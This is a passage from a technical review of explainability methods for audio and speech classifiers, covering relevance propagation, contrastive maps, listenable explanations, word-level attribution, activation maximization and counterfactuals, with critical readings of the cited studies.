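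Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the label's logit and passes it backwards through the network. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, describe it as decomposing a decision in terms of the input variables. Each unit j divides its relevance R_j among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its value:

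R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / Σ_h a_h w_hj) R_j

Here a_i is the value of input i, w_ij is the weight connecting it to unit j, and the sum over h covers all inputs to unit j. If a unit with a relevance of 6 received 2 from one input and 1 from another, it passes back 4 to the first and 2 to the second. Apart from the constants that networks add at each layer, the total relevance stays equal to the logit. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to 0 and the relevance can become very large, so practical versions add a small constant to the denominator or treat positive and negative contributions separately.

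### Why "tree" instead of "three"?

The developer also has to choose which score to explain. Most software explains the label that the classifier chose, which can mislead when the classifier is wrong, because "tree" and "three" share most of their sounds. In this invented example, a recording of "three" gets a logit of 4.0 for "tree" and 3.5 for "three", and the developer removes one sound at a time:

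| Sound removed | "tree" logit | "three" logit | Importance for "tree" | Importance for "three" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 3.5 | | | |
| "th" | 3.2 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "r" | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| "ee" | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.1 | −0.1 |

The "th" can explain why the classifier output "tree", because without it the output would be "three". Perhaps the hiss was so faint that the consonant resembled a "t". An explanation of "tree" alone would give the vowel by far the highest score, but the vowel supports "three" slightly more than "tree", so it can't explain the error.

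For an error, the developer should therefore explain the difference between the logits of the predicted and the true label:

D = z("tree") − z("three")

A contrastive explanation shows which parts of a recording raised the score for "tree" relative to the score for "three". With occlusion, Shapley values or integrated gradients, the developer can get it by subtracting the map for "three" from the map for "tree". This doesn't work with Grad-CAM maps, because ReLU has already discarded the negative values and the software usually rescales each map to run from 0 to 1. For Grad-CAM, the developer has to calculate the gradients of the difference between the two scores.

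The difference between logits is also easier to interpret than a probability. It equals the logarithm of p("tree")/p("three"), so the logits of the other labels don't affect it. If removing a sound raises only the logit of "two", the probability of "tree" falls, but the difference between the logits of "tree" and "three" stays the same.

A contrastive map is useful only if the method gives different maps for different labels. In *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*, Xu, Plumbley and Wang (2026) tested this on a network that identifies speakers. They joined one second of one person's speech to one second of another's in a single spectrogram, then computed a map for each speaker. The table gives the share of each map's energy that fell on the first speaker's half.

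| Method and layer | Map for the first speaker | Map for the second speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 76.3% | 19.6% |
| LayerCAM, last layer | 57.7% | 48.2% |
| Grad-CAM, first layer | 50.4% | 53.3% |
| LayerCAM, first layer | 51.7% | 46.1% |

Only Grad-CAM on the last layer clearly followed the speaker. That result comes from a single spectrogram, but a second experiment, on many recordings, shows why choosing a layer is difficult. Xu and colleagues masked the cells with the highest values in each map and scored the map by how early the network's accuracy fell. LayerCAM scored 15.50 on the first layer and 9.52 on the last, while Grad-CAM scored about 10.1 on both. So the LayerCAM maps that made accuracy fall earliest distinguished the two speakers poorly.

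Xu and colleagues suggest that early maps trace the formants, the bright bands produced by resonances in the mouth and throat, while later maps are broader and include more silence. Masking the same number of cells therefore removes more speech with an early map than with a later one. When a model confuses two labels, the speaker test seems more relevant, because a map can mark important speech without showing which label that speech supports.

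### How a spectrogram differs from a photograph

An object in a photograph usually hides whatever is behind it, whereas sounds that occur together add up. If speech contributes s to a cell of the spectrogram and a hum contributes h, the energy of the cell is

|s + h|² = |s|² + |h|² + 2|s||h| cos φ

where φ is the phase difference, which measures how far the two waves are out of step. Two sounds with an energy of 1 each can produce any energy from 0 to 4. If an attribution method marks this cell, the developer can't tell whether the speech or the hum was responsible.

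The two axes of a spectrogram also have different meanings. Moving a pattern sideways only changes when the sound occurs, but moving it upwards raises the pitch and may turn one vowel into another, whereas a cup in a photograph is still a cup wherever it appears. A single sound can also occupy several separate places in a spectrogram. A voice with a pitch of 200 Hz also has energy at 400 Hz, 600 Hz and higher multiples, so a square patch often contains parts of several sounds but no complete sound.

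Filling a patch with zeros to mask it can produce a sound of average level instead of silence, because many systems rescale the spectrogram so that its average value is 0. True silence can be just as unnatural, and in Rubio and colleagues' experiments, added zeros were enough to change a detector's labels.

Few people can read the resulting explanation. *Explainability for Speech Models* (Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024) compares input formats and shows that each limits what an explanation can contain. A waveform shows when something happened but reveals little about frequency. A spectrogram shows both, but interpreting it takes training. Some systems use mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compact summary of the spectrum that even experts can hardly relate to particular sounds. Fucci and colleagues recommend explaining both time and frequency whenever the model's input contains both.

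Relevance maps can still suggest a hypothesis when the pattern is simple. For *AudioMNIST*, Becker and colleagues (2018) collected 30,000 recordings of spoken digits and trained networks to recognise the digit or the speaker's sex. Layer-wise relevance propagation showed that the spectrogram network for sex relied mainly on low frequencies, where the pitch of the voice appears. They rescaled the frequency axis so that the men's voices resembled the women's and vice versa. Accuracy fell to 20.3%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the change had reversed most of the outputs. This result confirms that the network used the position of frequency patterns, but rescaling moves the formants as well as the pitch, so the test doesn't separate their effects.

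For the digits, Becker and colleagues set 1% of the waveform's samples to zero. Accuracy was 92% when they chose the samples at random, 85% when they chose the loudest, and 77% when they chose those with the highest relevance. Relevance was therefore a better guide than loudness to which samples the model relied on, but a developer can't tell from scattered samples which sound they belong to.

### Explanations to listen to

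Becker and colleagues also turned relevance maps into sound, and participants in their user study found the sounds easier to interpret than the pictures. A spectrogram has no phase, so most methods that produce sound reuse the phase of the original recording.

Other researchers apply LIME to parts that people can hear. SLIME (SoundLIME) divides a recording into equal stretches of time, frequency bands or both. AudioLIME first separates the recording into sources, such as the voice and instruments in a song, then switches them on and off. To debug the spoken-command classifier, a developer could separate the speech from the background and check whether the label depends on the background. But poor separation could skew the result, since traces of speech often remain in the background track.

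*Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022) points out that AudioLIME works only if the developer knows in advance what sources to expect. Its example is a household device that reports an alarm while a dog barks and a baby cries. A useful explanation would play back the alarm, or at least the part the classifier responded to.

To produce such explanations, Parekh and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a spectrogram X as the product of two matrices without negative numbers:

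X ≈ WH

Each column of W is a frequency pattern, and the matching row of H gives its strength over time. One pattern might represent the alarm's tone and another a bark. Parekh and colleagues first learned W from the training recordings and kept it fixed. They then trained a second network, the interpreter, which takes the classifier's internal values and produces H. Its training loss penalises outputs that differ from the classifier's, poor reconstruction of X, and the use of many patterns at once.

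The interpreter computes its own label from the strength z_k of each pattern, pooled over time, and a weight θ_ck for each label c. The relevance of pattern k is its share of that label's score, relative to the largest share:

r_k = z_k θ_ck / max_l |z_l θ_cl|

To play the patterns above a threshold, the program multiplies each cell of the original spectrogram by the fraction of that cell's reconstructed energy that comes from those patterns.

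The weights θ belong to the interpreter, so the sound explains the output of a model that only imitates the classifier. If the classifier labels a recording "tree" and the interpreter outputs "three", the explanation is of little use for that error. A developer should check that the two labels match before listening to the sound. *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2023) also presents a model that is interpretable by design, which in principle avoids this problem.

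*Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (Paissan et al., 2024) drops the fixed patterns and trains a decoder to turn the classifier's internal values into a mask M with values between 0 and 1. Training rewards the decoder if the classifier still outputs the same label for the part the mask keeps, M ⊙ X, but not for the rest, (1 − M) ⊙ X, where ⊙ multiplies the two grids cell by cell. On a collection of city sounds, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives on the usual measures, and its masks were generally smaller than those of Grad-CAM and *Listen to Interpret*. The comparison favours the decoder somewhat, because several of the measures test nearly the same thing it was trained to do.

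*Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers* (2024) extends the method to classifiers that match a recording to written descriptions instead of a fixed list of labels. The tests of both methods used environmental sounds. The methods may be less useful for speech, because a listener can recognise a siren or a bark by itself but may learn little from 50 milliseconds of a consonant.

### Words, phonemes and tokens

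For spoken sentences, the natural parts are words. Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, used a speech recogniser to find where each word begins and ends, then replaced words with zeros and measured the change in the model's probabilities. They removed either one word at a time or, with LIME, random combinations. These are the attributions for a command from Fluent Speech Commands, for which the model outputs an action, an object and a location:

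| Output | "turn" | "up" | "the" | "bedroom" | "heat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| Object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
| Location: bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

Pastor and colleagues find these scores reasonable, and most of them are. But "the" scores as high as "turn" for the action, even though it doesn't indicate whether to increase or decrease anything. The estimated word boundary may have fallen too early, so that removing "the" also cut off the end of "up", or the sudden gap may have disturbed the model, but we can't tell which from the scores.

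Averages over many recordings can reveal a wrong association. The word "pause" correctly supported the action "deactivate", but in some commands it also supported "decrease". A developer could listen to those commands and check how often "pause" occurs with each label in the training data.

Word-level attribution would miss many of the shortcuts that partial-input tests have uncovered. Pastor and colleagues leave out pauses and the ends of recordings, assuming these carry no meaning and so don't affect the label. The silences in the Pitt corpus and the ASVspoof data show that this assumption can be badly wrong. Adding every gap to the list of parts would be an easy improvement.

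Words are also too large a unit for the running example, because a recording in Speech Commands contains only one. In *Explainable AI for Speech Data*, a master's thesis on speech recognition, Gatto argues that word-level explanations hide problems visible only at the level of phonemes, the individual speech sounds. Confusing "three" with "tree" is one such problem.

Fucci and colleagues object to choosing words or phonemes in advance at all. Speech models process short frames or single samples, so they recommend calculating attributions for those and adding them up into phonemes or words afterwards. This keeps the detail and lets the developer choose the unit later. Adding up works for integrated gradients and relevance propagation because they divide a total among the parts of the input. It doesn't work for occlusion scores. In the "six" example, the occlusion scores of the two hisses add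 up to 0, but removing both hisses at once lowers the model's score by 2.

A speech recogniser produces a sequence of words, and each needs its own explanation. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, computed a map for every token, which is the word or piece of a word that the model outputs in one step. They started from the attention weights, which determine how much each moment of the audio contributes to a token inside the network. A network has many sets of these weights, and some are spread so widely that they indicate no particular moment. For weights a_t over T time steps, Ranjan and colleagues calculated the entropy H and a confidence w:

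H = −Σ a_t log a_t

w = (1 − H/log T)^(1/τ)

where τ is a setting that controls how strongly spread-out weights count against a set. Attention spread evenly over the whole recording has a confidence of 0, and attention on a single step has a confidence of 1. If T is 1,500 and the attention is spread evenly over 15 steps, w is 0.63 with τ = 1. The method averages the sets in each layer according to their confidence and combines the layers. It also multiplies the weights by the gradient of the token's log-probability, which reduces the influence of attention that hardly affects the output.

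Ranjan and colleagues tested their method on Whisper with LibriSpeech recordings and compared the moments it marked with the actual position of each word. On a normalised scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.72, compared with 0.55 for LIME, 0.58 for SHAP, 0.60 for integrated gradients, 0.62 for occlusion and 0.73 for SaCo, another method based on attention. The abstract reports a 32% improvement in faithfulness, but the score for removing the marked audio was only 12% better than SaCo's (0.45 compared with 0.51, where lower is better), and that difference is about the size of the variation between runs.

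When a recogniser confuses two similar words, such as "three" and "tree", a good map should mark the same fraction of a second whichever word it writes, so finding that moment is only the first step in explaining the error. The maps may be more useful when the recogniser adds a word that nobody said, since they could show whether it derived the word from a cough, a noise or the preceding word.

### Where, but not what

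A map that marks the vowel in "three" doesn't show whether the model responded to the vowel's pitch, timbre, loudness or length, because all of these affect the same cells. Nasr, Ren and Johnson (2025), in *Beyond Saliency*, tried to identify which properties of the sound mattered in emotion recognition. They trained a network on recordings of 91 actors speaking with six emotions, on which it reached 63% accuracy. They then made maps with occlusion and a variant of relevance propagation, found the five 0.15-second windows with the highest relevance in each recording, and measured the sound in those windows.

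In correctly labelled recordings, the marked windows had an average loudness of 2.03 sones (a unit of perceived loudness) for anger and 0.19 for sadness. This agrees with research on emotional speech, but most of the contrast was already present in the whole recordings. The windows were only 0.43 sones louder than the whole recording for anger and 0.03 for sadness, so the whole recordings averaged roughly 1.60 and 0.16. Choosing windows at random, without using the maps, would have shown nearly the same contrast.

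The results for pitch are weaker still. Angry speech usually has a high pitch, but the marked windows were 2.55 semitones lower than the angry recordings as a whole. For sadness, the average pitch in the windows was about 34 Hz (3.80 semitones above 27.5 Hz), far below a normal speaking voice. The software probably counted moments without any pitch as zero.

In the recordings the network mislabeled, the marked windows were about equally loud for anger (0.45 sones) and sadness (0.43). Nasr and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations become less plausible when the model errs. If they grouped these recordings by true emotion, a simpler interpretation is that the network fails on quiet anger and loud sadness. A developer could test this without any map by comparing the loudness of correctly and incorrectly labeled recordings. Even if the test supported this interpretation, the network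 might be using a cue other than loudness, since angry voices also tend to be higher and rougher.

*XSQ-AST* (Heritage, Resti and colleagues, 2026) explains a model that rates synthetic speech for overall quality and has separate outputs for noise, interruptions, unnatural timbre and loudness. A map for the loudness output therefore shows both the kind of fault and its position. Forty listeners marked the faulty passages in 30 recordings. The best method overall, which combines attention weights across layers, had a median rank correlation of 0.44 with their marks. A version of Grad-CAM did better for loudness (0.63), and another attention method did better for timbre (0.73). There were only six recordings per property on average, so these differences between methods may not hold for a larger set. A spoken-command classifier has no such outputs, so its developer has to separate the properties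 in another way.

One way is to alter a single property and measure the effect, as Pastor and colleagues did alongside their word scores. They made several altered versions x̃ of each recording, for example with the pitch shifted by different amounts, and averaged the fall in the label's probability f:

r = average of [f(x) − f(x̃)]

For "Turn up the bedroom heat", added noise lowered the probability of the location "bedroom" by an average of 0.60, and raising the pitch lowered it by 0.33. The outputs changed only when the pitch moved by three semitones or more. Playing the command at double speed sharply reduced the probability of "increase", perhaps because the opening words became hard to understand.

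Pastor and colleagues infer that a model relies on a property if changing it alters the prediction. That inference is too strong for noise, because adding noise also covers up the words. Averaging the effects of different versions of a recording can also hide a dependency, because a fall of 0.4 in one version and a rise of 0.4 in another cancel out. Pastor and colleagues avoid this second problem by also plotting each version's effect separately.

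These alterations apply to the whole recording, so they don't show where the property matters. To find out, a developer can alter only the part that a contrastive map marks. If the map for a mislabelled "three" marks the "th", the developer could make that hiss louder without changing its length or the rest of the word, then calculate D again. Separately, they could lengthen the hiss without changing its loudness. If only the louder hiss makes D negative, the classifier probably mislabelled the recording because the "th" was too faint.

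## What does the model take a word to sound like?

An attribution map explains the label of a single recording. To find out what a classifier responds to more generally, a developer can use activation maximization, which searches for the input that gives a chosen word the highest possible score. If the result for "tree" sounds like someone saying "tree", the classifier probably responds to roughly the right sounds. If it also contains a hum, the classifier may be using the hum as a shortcut, which the developer can test.

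### Why the search ends in noise

Training changes a network's weights to suit the recordings. Activation maximization keeps the weights θ fixed and changes the input x instead, looking for the one with the highest logit z for word c:

x* = argmax_x z_c(x; θ)

The search usually starts from random numbers. At each step, the program calculates how each cell of the spectrogram affects the logit, then changes all the cells slightly in the direction that raises it:

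x ← x + α ∂z_c/∂x

Here α is the step size. The search ends near a local maximum, where small changes no longer raise the logit, so different starting points can give different results.

Maximizing the probability instead of the logit often fails. Mishra, Stoller and colleagues tried it on a classifier that detects singing in *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks* (2019). The probability reached 0 or 1 after very few steps, and the search stalled because the gradient almost vanishes at those values.

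The search usually produces something that looks and sounds like noise, yet the classifier labels it "tree" with near certainty. To see how this can happen, suppose a simplified classifier computes the logit for "tree" as a weighted sum of the 3,920 cells in a 98-by-40 spectrogram. Every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and the cells typically vary by about 1. Raising the cells with positive weights and lowering the others, each by 0.02, adds 3,920 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 3.92 to the logit. If the other logits stay the same, the odds of "tree" against any other word rise about fiftyfold. No single cell changes noticeably, and the pattern of changes looks random.

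Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but many tiny changes can add up in them too. Training does little to prevent this because it uses only real recordings, a very small fraction of all possible spectrograms. The classifier also labels the rest, and the search can end at any of them.

Adversarial examples exploit the same effect, but they start from a real recording. An attacker changes the recording as little as possible so that people still hear "three" while the classifier outputs "tree". Activation maximization doesn't require the input to stay close to any recording. In both cases the changes tend to look random, so they expose a weakness in the classifier without showing which speech sounds it normally uses.

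Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*, measured how small such a change can be for music genre classifiers. They split each 30-second clip into about 240,000 frequencies, found a small set that was enough to preserve the label, and altered the most influential ones. Altering one frequency changed the label 58% of the time, and altering five changed it for 78% of the clips. They also combined several of these small sets into new audio, and the classifiers still gave it the original label although it didn't sound like music.

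### Searching only among natural inputs

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, found a way to get realistic results for photographs. They used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. Instead of changing the pixels directly, they searched for the best code y for the generator G:

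ŷ = argmax_y [z_c(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

The gradient passes back through the classifier and then through the generator to the code, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. The term λ‖y‖ penalises large codes. Nguyen and colleagues also limited each number in the code to a range based on the codes of real photographs, so the search can reach only pictures the generator makes from fairly ordinary codes.

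The results can point to a shortcut. The picture for "lawn mower" included grass, which suggests that the classifier associates grass with that label. But the generator was trained on the same collection of photographs, so it might add grass to any picture of a lawn mower.

To find out how much the generator contributes, Nguyen and colleagues trained three more classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. They made the altered photographs by rearranging the quarters of each picture for the first classifier, swapping the colour channels for the second, and blurring the pictures for the third. The generator had learned only from ordinary photographs, yet its pictures for the altered classes showed the same alterations. The classifier therefore strongly influenced the pictures, although the generator may still have added details such as the grass.

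In another experiment, they synthesised videos for a classifier of human activities. The frames did not follow one another smoothly, which suggested that the classifier ignores their order. To test this, they shuffled the frames of a real video, which hardly affected the label.

However, a recognisable synthetic "tree" would not show that a classifier can tell the word from "three". Classes with very low accuracy still produced recognisable pictures, and the pictures for similar animals, such as the hartebeest and the impala, were sometimes almost identical. A developer could instead maximize the difference z("tree") − z("three"), so that sounds common to both words no longer help. Nguyen and colleagues tried something similar by maximizing probabilities, which also depend on the other labels. They got distinct patterns for Indian and African elephants but could not fully interpret them.

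### Listening to synthetic commands

Soomro and colleagues applied the method to their spoken-command classifier. Their generator was the decoder of an autoencoder they trained on Speech Commands. The encoder compresses a mel spectrogram into a latent code, and the decoder reconstructs the spectrogram from that code. They converted the resulting spectrograms into sound with WaveNet, a network that generates waveforms, using a published copy that had been trained on recordings of a single reader.

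They ran the search with and without the decoder. Starting from random noise, they generated 10,000 samples for each of the 35 words. They also started from real test recordings and raised the score of the correct word. A second classifier, trained separately to the same specifications, then labelled the samples that had started from noise. Five people rated the clarity of each of 650 samples on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

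| Measure | Without decoder | With decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Intended label from the original classifier | 96.8% | 92.1% |
| Intended label from the second classifier | 7.6% | 67.5% |
| Words rated above 1.5, starting from noise | 1 of 35 | 23 of 35 |
| Average rating, starting from real recordings | 3.58 | 2.97 |

The second classifier gave samples made without the decoder the intended label only 7.6% of the time, not far above the 2.9% expected from guessing. The patterns that raised the first classifier's score must therefore have depended largely on its particular weights. The second classifier gave the decoder's samples the intended label much more often, so those samples contained patterns that both networks associate with the words.

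These patterns may not be speech. Both classifiers learned from Speech Commands, so if a certain background noise often accompanies "tree" in that dataset, both may respond to it. Testing the patterns on a recogniser trained on different recordings would be a stricter check.

The second classifier often mislabeled recordings of "up", "tree" and "go" as other words. For "tree", either classifier could be responding to the wrong sounds. The dataset has relatively few recordings of "tree", but "up" and "go" are among its more common words, so a lack of examples can't explain all three errors.

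The listening test was lenient. A rating of 1 meant that a sample had no structure of speech, and 2 meant poor but audible speech, so an average of 1.5 is halfway between the two. Soomro and colleagues tested only samples that had received the intended label, and they told the raters which word to expect. Someone who has just read "tree" may hear it in an otherwise meaningless sound. Asking people to type the word they hear would avoid this, and a sample for "tree" that most people hear as "three" would be a useful clue.

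The order reversed when the search started from real recordings, because encoding and decoding smooth the spectrogram and add distortions. Without the decoder, the search leaves most of the original speech intact and adds scattered changes, much like those in an adversarial example. These samples got higher ratings because they were mostly ordinary recordings, so the ratings don't show that the changes were more informative.

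### Choosing a realistic score

An autoencoder learns to reconstruct codes that come from real recordings, but it may produce something unnatural from other codes. Soomro and colleagues describe no penalty or limit to keep the codes in the usual range. Mishra and colleagues dealt with this by using a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce samples that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. They trained it on spectrograms of pop music and used it to study the singing detector. Their objective was

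ẑ = argmax_z [a(G(z)) + λ log p(z)]

where a is the classifier's logit for singing, z is the generator's code, and p is the distribution of the random codes used in training. This was a normal distribution centred on zero, so the second term equals −λ‖z‖²/2 plus a constant and keeps the code close to those the generator had learned to handle.

The result also depends on λ, the step size and the number of steps. Mishra and colleagues tried 27 combinations and generated 50 examples with each. They compared the logits of these examples with those of the 50 real excerpts that had the highest logits. If μ is the average and v the variance of each group, the distance between the real group r and the generated group g is

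d = (μ_r − μ_g)² + v_r + v_g − 2√(v_r v_g)

The distance was 1.7 for the best combination, 35.9 for the median and 1,557.7 for the worst. The worst produced logits as high as 78 and sounds with about ten times the maximum energy of real recordings. The best made only small changes to the generator's original output and took 100 steps. Examples with a score typical of real singing were therefore more realistic than those with the highest score the search could reach. Mishra and colleagues judged this from spectrograms and left larger listening tests for later.

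With the best settings, maximizing the logit added harmonic sounds, with few drum hits and little energy below the vocal range. Minimizing it produced more drums and bass. Mishra and colleagues see this as evidence that the classifier has learned the concept of singing. The harmonic sounds support that, but pop singers usually perform over drums and bass, so the absence of these instruments isn't part of what a voice sounds like. The classifier may partly rely on drums as evidence against singing. Mixing louder drums into sung excerpts would test this.

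### What the highest score leaves out

Even a realistic example shows only an input with a very high score. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this problem in *Don't trust your eyes* by building a network that produced misleading visualisations. They added a small circuit that distinguished photographs from synthesised pictures with 99.5% accuracy. One output responded to feathers in photographs but to doughnuts in synthesised pictures. Activation maximization therefore produced a doughnut, although the output ignored doughnuts in photographs. When they scrambled the visualisations of every output in this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

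Geirhos and colleagues found a similar mismatch in an unmodified network. They compared the network's internal values for photographs of a class with those for synthesised pictures of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of values differed about as much as those for photographs of different classes. They became more similar only in the last third. The researchers recommend using activation maximization to explore what a network might do, but not to confirm it.

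Geirhos and colleagues also proved that activation maximization has a theoretical limit. Suppose two classifiers give their highest "tree" score to the same clean recording, but the second gives almost as high a score to any recording with a hum. Activation maximization could return that recording for both and miss the second classifier's response to hum. The proof covers neural networks in general: knowing the inputs with the highest and lowest scores, and the scores themselves, doesn't guarantee that you can correctly predict even whether a new input will score closer to the top or the bottom.

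This result covers the worst case, so it doesn't mean the method usually misleads. The comparison also used pictures made without a learned generator, and a decoder might bring the internal values closer to those of natural inputs. The developers of the spoken-command classifier could check this by comparing the values for synthetic samples of "tree", real recordings of "tree" and recordings of other words.

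### Did differences between speakers cause the errors?

Soomro and colleagues then used the method to investigate the 17.25% of test recordings their classifier mislabelled. They used the search to raise the score of each recording's correct word, and plotted the latent codes before and after. Codes in areas where several words overlapped moved towards clearer groups, while many codes already in clear groups hardly moved.

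They then coloured the plot by speaker. Codes from the same speaker moved apart, and codes for the same word moved in the same direction whoever had spoken it. They took this as a "strong indication" that speaker variation played a large part in the errors.

Speaker variation is a plausible cause, but the movement on the plot is weak evidence for it. The search raises the correct word's score in every recording, so it would probably produce the same pattern whatever the cause. If a passing lorry had drowned out a "three", the search would still push the recording's code towards other recordings of "three" and away from the same speaker's recordings of "seven". Soomro and colleagues did not compare recordings affected by speaker differences with those affected by noise, so we can't tell from their plot which explanation is right.

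The plot itself also distorts the codes. They drew it with t-SNE, a method that places codes with many dimensions on a flat picture. It converts the distances between codes into probabilities p_ij that are high for close neighbours, does the same for the points on the picture to get q_ij, and moves the points to minimise

Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

Pairs of distant codes have a p_ij close to 0 and contribute almost nothing to this sum, so t-SNE mainly preserves close neighbours, and the gaps between groups can be misleading. Directions on the plot also have no fixed meaning, so two parallel arrows can represent different changes in sound.

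The autoencoder also affects the plot. It arranges the codes to help it reconstruct spectrograms, and this arrangement may have little to do with the properties the classifier uses. Encoding and decoding a recording also smooths the sound, which could change some labels even if the code isn't moved. Soomro and colleagues could have measured this by decoding the misclassified recordings without moving their codes and counting how many labels became correct.

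Even a clear difference between speakers would not show that their voices caused it. The volunteers for Speech Commands used their own phones and laptops, so each speaker number also corresponds to a microphone and often a room. Soomro and colleagues suggest adjusting the classifier to reduce the problem, but they did not train and test a repaired version.

### Changing the voice but not the word

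Voice conversion offers a more direct test. The developers could first check whether the errors are concentrated among certain speakers, as in a subgroup search. They could then convert each misclassified recording into voices that the classifier usually gets right and voices that it often gets wrong. Because the same software makes both versions, they should contain similar distortions.

Suppose converting the recordings into easy voices corrects 40% of the errors and converting them into difficult voices corrects 38%. Most of the improvement would then come from the conversion itself, perhaps because it removes background noise. If the difficult voices corrected only 10%, the voice would probably matter a lot. The developers should also convert correctly labelled recordings into difficult voices and see whether the model then mislabels them. People who don't know the labels should check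 that the words haven't changed, since a conversion that blurs the "th" could turn "three" into "tree".

To test a repair, the developers could train two new versions of the classifier, one with additional recordings of new speakers and the other with the same number of additional recordings of existing speakers. If speaker variation is the main cause of the errors, the first version should make clearly fewer errors on speakers in neither training set. Training each version several times would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

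Changing the voice without changing anything else is hard. *Beyond Prompt Adherence* (2026) finds that when speech generators follow a request such as "a deep voice", samples for the same request often differ in how much else about the voice changes. A tester can therefore generate several versions, measure their loudness, length and background noise, and keep the one closest to the original on these measures.

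Dar and Ross (2026), in *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors*, used voice conversion to test whether fake-speech detectors rely on the speaker's identity. They first gave each recording a sensitivity score without altering it. If ℓ is the detector's logit for "fake" and cos(A, S_i) is the similarity between the voice in recording A and speaker S_i, they calculated

p_i = σ(ℓ + 5 cos(A, S_i)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

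for ten speakers. The sensitivity score is the spread of the ten probabilities, measured as the gap between their upper and lower quartiles. For each of two detectors, Dar and Ross then took 250 genuine recordings with high sensitivity scores and 250 with low ones, all correctly labelled, and converted them to other voices. The output probability changed 19 times as much in the high group as in the low group for one detector and 31 times as much for the other.

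Dar and Ross interpret this as support for their score, but the difference may have little to do with the speaker. Their score is high mainly when the original probability is close to 0.5, where a change in the logit has the largest effect on the probability. Raising a logit by 2 increases the probability by 0.46 if the logit starts at −1, but by only 0.016 if it starts at −6. Comparing changes in the logit, or choosing groups with the same original probabilities, would avoid this problem.

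Their test also had a problem specific to fake-speech detection. Voice conversion turns a genuine recording into a synthetic one, so a good detector should respond to the conversion even if it ignores the speaker's identity. A spoken-command classifier should output the same word after conversion, so it is better suited to this kind of test.

### The smallest natural correction

Soomro and colleagues raised the score of the correct word as far as they could, which may change the input far more than correcting the label requires. A counterfactual explanation looks for the smallest change that gives a different label. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) also requires the changes to be plausible, meaning realistic and similar to the inputs the model learned from. This requirement rules out both adversarial noise and the frequency changes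 used by Kelly and Chockler.

Soomro and colleagues' autoencoder could be a starting point. For a recording of "three" that the classifier labels "tree", let y₀ be its latent code and D = z("tree") − z("three"). A developer could look for the code y that minimises

max(0, D(G(y)) + m) + λ‖y − y₀‖²

The first part is 0 once the logit of "three" is higher by at least the margin m, and the second penalises distance from the original code. The developer should compare the result with G(y₀), the decoded original, because comparing it with the recording itself would also show the effects of smoothing. If G(y₀) already gets the right label, the autoencoder has removed the cause of the error and can't help explain it.

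Several recent audio methods do part of this. *Audio Explanation Synthesis with Generative Foundation Models* (Akman, Sun and Schuller, 2024) trains classifiers on the latent codes of EnCodec, a network that compresses and reconstructs sound. It uses integrated gradients to find the most important values in a code and replaces some of the values with those of encoded noise. On Speech Commands, keeping only the most important 10% of values preserved the classifier's label for 79.1% of recordings, compared with 6.6% for a random 10%. Removing the most important 1% lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 20.4%.

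For emotional speech, keeping the top 10% of the code preserved only 21.9% of the labels, compared with 57.7% when Akman and colleagues selected 10% of the audio. But removing the top 10% of the code made the classifier label most recordings "neutral". In one example, removing the top 20% made the spectrogram of a happily spoken "rain" look more like that of a neutral one. The edited version is close to a counterfactual, but they measured the labels on the edited codes. The classifier might label the decoded sound differently, so a listener can't be sure of hearing what the classifier responded to.

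Removing one source from a mixture gives a more natural change, though not necessarily the smallest one. *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence* (2026) uses this method on audio-language models. In one example, a recording contains a creaking door and footsteps, and the question is whether there is a creaking door. The measure is M = log p(present) − log p(absent), so a positive value means that the model favours "present":

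| Recording | Correct answer | M |
|---|---|---|
| Door and footsteps | Present | 3.63 |
| Footsteps only | Absent | 2.87 |
| Door only | Present | 0.88 |

The model answers the original question correctly, but removing the footsteps reduces M much more than removing the door. Changing the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because M is higher for the recording without the door than for the one with only the door.

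Speech synthesisers could provide finer changes. *Counterfactual Activation Editing for Post-hoc Prosody and Mispronunciation Correction in TTS Models* (2025) uses the same kind of gradient step as activation maximization to change a synthesiser's internal values until a classifier of those values detects the desired property, such as a higher pitch. The method is designed to correct synthetic speech, but a developer could use it to make versions of "three" that differ in pitch and see which ones the command classifier mislabels.

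In computer vision, *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses properties that people can name to guide its changes to a picture, and limits those changes to the most relevant parts. A version for speech would need names for the properties of a sound, such as a weak "th" or a distant microphone, and training examples of those properties.

A single counterfactual may depend on the decoder or on chance, so a developer should produce counterfactuals for many errors and measure what they have in common. If most corrections for "three" reduce the background noise and leave the voice unchanged, noise is a more likely cause of the errors than speaker variation. To test this, the developer can reduce the noise in the original recordings without using the decoder and count how many labels become correct.

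## What do the units inside the network respond to?

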